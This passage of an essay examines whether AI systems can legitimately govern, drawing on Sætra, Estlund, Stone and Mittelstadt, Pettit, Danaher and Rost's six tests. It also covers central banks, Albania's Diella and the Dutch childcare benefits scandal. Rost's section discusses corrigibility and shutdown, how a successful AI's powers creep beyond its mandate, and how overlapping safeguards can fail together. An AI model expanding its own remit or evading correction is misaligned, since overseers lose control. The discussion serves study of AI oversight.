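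The jury comparison gives the town's system only limited support. A defendant could object to a jury that decided by tossing a coin even if the verdict was right, so good results aren't enough by themselves. Somebody would have to show that the system reached its budgets competently. The comparison is also more useful for ruling out bad rulers than for choosing good ones. A defendant may be entitled to a competent judge, but that doesn't give the cleverest lawyer in court the right to decide the case.

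### The magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, builds a case for AI rule from three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should carry out the policies that do best by that standard.
3. In some areas of science, engineering and economics, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies.

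To set aside technical doubts about the third premise, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and limits, and it returns policies. It has outperformed human experts in rigorous tests and made no known major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

Sætra considers five objections to government by AI. The first two are that people may need to take part in politics to live well, and that they may not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. He replies that most people take little part in policy now. The third is that perhaps machines should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. He replies that a ban on such decisions would rule out brake assistance in cars. The fourth is that nobody can follow the machine's reasoning, but he argues that politicians already rely on experts they don't understand. The fifth is that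 it may be unclear who answers for the machine's mistakes. He suggests that a council of people, or the system's makers, could bear responsibility.

The reply about experts is weaker than the one about brakes. If citizens can't understand their officials' decisions, that is a reason to make officials explain them, not to accept a government that is even harder to understand. Sætra answers that AI rule only has to be better than what exists. His second objection also concerns whether people will believe a government is legitimate, which is different from whether it is legitimate.

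The defence holds only if people set the society's goals democratically, supervise the system, and can step in or scale it back. Sætra also warns that putting an AI in power partly means giving power to the companies that make it, which mostly want profit. The box avoids this problem only because it has no maker. Sætra didn't think the AI of 2020 could do the job, and in Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra* he suggested that democracies always contain some technocracy but should be wary of going "all out".

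His division of labour, in which people choose goals and machines choose means, is hard to maintain because choosing means also involves choosing between values. One of his examples is an AI that sets speed limits to keep traffic moving while minimising casualties. If a lower limit would save one life a year but add 400,000 hours to drivers' journeys, the system needs a figure for how many hours a life is worth.

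### From expert to boss

The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people should be in charge because they know best. Danaher sets out the argument Estlund resists: some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them; some people are better at recognising those outcomes; and decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. Estlund can accept that experts exist and reject the conclusion, because he thinks power over others needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, and they may suspect that any educated elite shares biases nobody has noticed.

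A ten-year record would let residents judge an AI by its results instead of arguing about its wisdom, but they would still have to agree on what counts as a good result. Someone who cares more about her faith than her happiness, for example, could accept every figure in a happiness survey and still deny that the system had governed well.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) separates the questions of who should hold power, how they should use it, and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how power is used, and good outcomes concern its ends, but none of these settles who should hold it. In the paper's example, a brilliant investor would manage his friend's money better than she does, because she spends on impulse, but this doesn't entitle him to manage it.

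The example has a weakness. The friend can run her own finances without affecting anyone else's, but a town needs one budget, and somebody has to decide it for everyone. Stone and Mittelstadt seem to recognise this. When they turn to democracy, they object to some people having more influence than others over decisions that bind everyone. They no longer object to power limiting people's freedom, which is unavoidable in collective life. The objection to unequal influence applies to the town if the engineers who maintain the system can shape the budget more than any resident can.

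Good results still matter on this view. Stone and Mittelstadt note that apartheid South Africa was right to enforce its law against murder, even though the regime was illegitimate. Similarly, residents might have good reason to follow the AI's budget this year, because the clinics would close without a budget, and still have a complaint about who wrote it.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl attacked rule by a wise minority, which he called guardianship. He doubted that any group had enough knowledge and virtue to be trusted with that much power. Rost points out that a sufficiently advanced AI might have enough knowledge, in which case the argument would need other support. Some comes from Dahl's distinction between relying on an expert and giving up control. A patient may follow nearly all her surgeon's advice, but she can refuse the operation or find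 another surgeon. The town would lose that option if it gave the system the final say.

### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to object to rule by an AI even if it never makes a bad decision. He defines freedom as non-domination: nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. An enslaved man with a kind master may do as he likes every day, but only because the master lets him. On this view, the town's residents are unfree if the system could close the clinic and nobody could stop it, even if it never would. They could be free under a system that made worse decisions if they could effectively overrule them.

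A supplier who holds the only password to the software has the power Pettit worries about, and so does a mayor who can alter its objective in private. They would have this power even if, as a critic could argue, software can't dominate anybody because, like a flood, it has no will of its own.

For Pettit, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. A legal right to overrule an AI isn't enough to give them that control. Suppose a council has this right but has dismissed everyone who knew how to draft a budget. If it rejects the AI's proposal, it has no alternative to adopt. To keep the right usable, the council would have to go on paying people to draft budgets, even though the AI does it better.

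### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher's own objection is that people may be unable to understand the basis for a decision, a problem he calls opacity. He distinguishes this from the more familiar worry that governments collect data in secret. A council could publish all its data and code, and residents could still have no idea why the budget cut bus services.

Keeping a person involved may not help. Danaher draws on the debate about military robots, where a machine with a human "in the loop" acts only on that person's command, while one with a human "on the loop" acts by itself but can be overridden. If the machine's reasoning is too complex to put into words, neither person has much basis for disagreeing with it. Danaher is pessimistic about the remedies, because refusing to use such systems would mean giving up their benefits, and he doubts that people can be brought back into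 the process without sacrificing other things they value.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only through the rights violations it leads to. This seems a useful refinement. A tenant who loses a repair grant without being told why can't prepare an appeal, so opacity deprives her of something she is owed, but an equally opaque program that times traffic lights may not violate anyone's rights.

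### Three ways to authorise a system

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three things other than good results that might give an AI the right to decide. One is consent, which works only if people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Defendants can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so consent can justify only minor uses of AI.

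Another possibility comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought a constitution's essentials should rest on reasons that no reasonable citizen would reject. Such reasons can support free speech or equal votes, but they don't settle more detailed questions. For example, reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may jail to avoid releasing one who will reoffend, yet engineers who build a risk score have to choose an answer.

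Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, which aims to give everyone equal influence. Voters don't need to make technical decisions. With insurance, for example, they elect a parliament, it passes laws, and companies set premiums within those laws. A town could do something similar if candidates campaigned on an AI system's objective and limits, the winners adopted them, and residents could appeal. Rich people would still have more influence than poor ones, but Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect vote confers some.

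They also warn that an old authorisation may not cover a new arrangement. When American courts began to use COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, its maker gained influence over who stayed in jail. Voters had authorised judges, but not the company, to have that influence.

### Rost's six tests

Rost combines many of these concerns into a test for any proposal to give an AI a governing role. He applies each part of the test to an existing institution, then to a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human institution. He assumes that this AI has a limited mandate and at least tries to fulfil it, and that people periodically decide whether to renew the mandate.

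| Test | What it asks | Rost's comparison | Type of failure for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | COMPAS in sentencing | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
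| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | European Commission | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Better design may help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better design may help |

Rost thinks institutional design might fix the last two failures. A single system creates a single point of failure, so a government could use several that check one another. Independent reviewers could enforce legal boundaries to keep an AI within its mandate. They would have to watch for three ways in which Rost says a successful system's powers grow. Legislatures may keep voting to give it more work, a crisis may push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between policy areas are already vague. Each step would look sensible. In the town,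 for example, a system that did well with housing might take over buses because tenants need to get to work.

He thinks design can't fix the other two structural failures. It is unclear what a justification to citizens would be if the AI's reasoning is beyond human understanding, or what it would mean for citizens to control an AI that is permanently far more capable than they are. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, similarly expects AI lawmakers to challenge theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins.

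Rost's most useful observation may be that safeguards can fail together. Suppose a government relies on three checks, each of which misses 20% of abuses. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of abuses get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three depend on the same overseers understanding the system, and those overseers misunderstand it 20% of the time, up to 20% get past. So published reasons, hearings and appeals together might protect the town no better than one of them would alone.

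One objection is that Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so an AI was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, with central banks doing fairly well. This only partly answers the objection, since an instrumentalist would reject some of the tests altogether. Rost also rejects any proposal that fails even one test, though he admits that no existing institution passes all six perfectly. And his worst results depend on the AI's reasoning being impossible for people to follow, even with full access to it. The town's system may be different, and if its reasoning is merely hard to inspect, better tools might solve much of the problem.

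### The central bank comparison

Democracies already let unelected experts pursue numerical targets. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Politicians gave up the power to set rates in 1997, partly because a government facing an election has a reason to cut them for a short boom, even if inflation rises later. The Bank publishes minutes and the votes of the nine committee members who set rates. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor has to write a public letter explaining why. Members of Parliament question the committee, and the government can decline to reappoint its members.

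UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the Bank of England's 2% target. The arrangement survived partly because everyone could see the miss, the governor had to explain it, and Parliament could have changed the Bank's powers. Rost stresses that such checks work because legislators, with help from their own economists, can judge the Bank's performance for themselves.

| Feature | Central bank | Could an AI share it? |
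|---|---|---|
| One target set by politicians | 2% inflation | Yes |
| Independent measurement | A separate statistics office measures prices | Yes, if somebody else runs the survey |
| Narrow remit | Mainly interest rates | Only for a narrow task |
| Published reasons | Minutes and individual votes | Partly, since its explanation may not describe how it reached the decision |
| Questioning by politicians | Parliamentary hearings | Partly, if councillors can judge the answers |
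| Replacement | New officials when terms end | Yes, if the council has an alternative ready |

Rost says that there is no equivalent to replacing an official when the decision-maker isn't a person. That seems too strong, because a council can switch to other software, perhaps more easily than a government can remove a governor. But unlike software, a governor who fears for her reputation has a reason to be careful beforehand. The council could put some of that pressure on the software's supplier through its contract.

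The difference in remit is a bigger problem for the comparison with the Bank. The Bank's decisions do have winners and losers, since higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers, but it has no power to close a school to reduce inflation. Life satisfaction is also a single number, but almost everything a council does affects it. An AI given a council's whole budget and told to raise life satisfaction would have a target as simple as the Bank's and far wider powers. The comparison supports a narrower use much better, such as an AI that schedules buses to meet a punctuality target while a separate office times the buses.

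### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella was already an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain documents. Rama said it would make public procurement, the awarding of government contracts, free of corruption. Procurement is a plausible place to try this, because software doesn't benefit from bribes.

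But people can corrupt a contract without bribing whoever compares the bids. Suppose two firms bid to build a road, and the system scores each bid out of 100 for price and quality.

| | Price | Quality | Price counts for 60% | Price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 60 | 78 | 75 |
| Firm B | 70 | 85 | 76 | 77.5 |

An official who knew the bids could choose the winner by choosing the weights, and the software would apply those weights exactly as set. Taking discretion away from the people who judge bids gives more power to the people who write the rules and run the system.

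In December 2025, the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated allegations that they had rigged public contracts. The case shows why it matters who controls such a system, though the allegations don't establish that anyone tampered with Diella.

Rama has since said that humans would still make the decisions. If so, Diella is closer to an adviser than a minister. That may be the better arrangement, because nobody can punish an avatar, while a losing bidder can sue a public body and voters can remove a prime minister.

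### Families who could not contest a score

In the Netherlands, people wrote and carried out the rules for childcare benefits, and an elected parliament passed them, but the result was still a disaster for many families. The state pays the benefits in advance and reclaims money from parents who turn out not to qualify. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk-scoring program to help choose which claims officials should check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the program treated lacking Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that officials checking a claim got no explanation of its score.

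Under the recovery rules, a small mistake could ruin a family. Suppose a family received €10,000 and should have paid €1,000 of the childcare costs itself, but could prove that it paid only €900. Officials could demand the whole €10,000 back. They accused some parents of deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, sometimes on thin evidence, and refused them ordinary repayment plans. Families often couldn't find out what they had done wrong. The highest administrative court upheld the strict approach until 2019. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents. A parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

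The program didn't rule anyone, and harsh laws and suspicious officials did much of the damage. But officials who didn't know why a score was high would have struggled to correct it, which is Danaher's point about humans in the loop. The affair also suggests that a vote isn't enough protection. Dutch voters could replace their government, but a mother with a €10,000 bill needed someone to look at her case that month. She needed to see the evidence against her and to reach an official or judge who could rule that the demand was wrong.

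### What the public says

Surveys on AI rule give very different results depending on the question. In 2019, IE University in Spain found that about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked about cutting the number of national members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI with access to the respondent's data, and 51% of Europeans were in favour. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but some people may also have supported the second proposal because it would reduce the number of politicians.

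A more recent survey, conducted by the Pew Research Center in June 2025, suggests that Americans' acceptance of AI depends on the task. Most accepted some role for it in looking for fraud in benefit claims, but a majority said it should have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. The Dutch affair shows that using AI to look for benefit fraud can be dangerous, even though it sounds useful.

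An experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) with 572 people in Germany compared ways of setting the European Union's budget. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm alone less legitimate than decisions by politicians. When politicians decided with an algorithm's help, participants rated the process and its results about as highly as those of the existing arrangement.

Public acceptance matters in practice. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a political crisis if it lacked "legitimacy", by which he means people's belief that power over them is rightful. He proposes that recognised public bodies make the rules, explain them in forms people already know, and offer an impartial review to anyone affected. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026)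 observe that arrangements stop working when people consider them illegitimate and so resist or withdraw from them.

People can also be wrong to accept an institution. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public thought well of the energy company Enron until its fraud was exposed, and that people become less inclined to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life. After ten good years, most of the town's residents would probably approve of the AI, including some who could no longer imagine a budget without it. The council would learn more by asking residents earlier, while it still had staff who could write a budget themselves.
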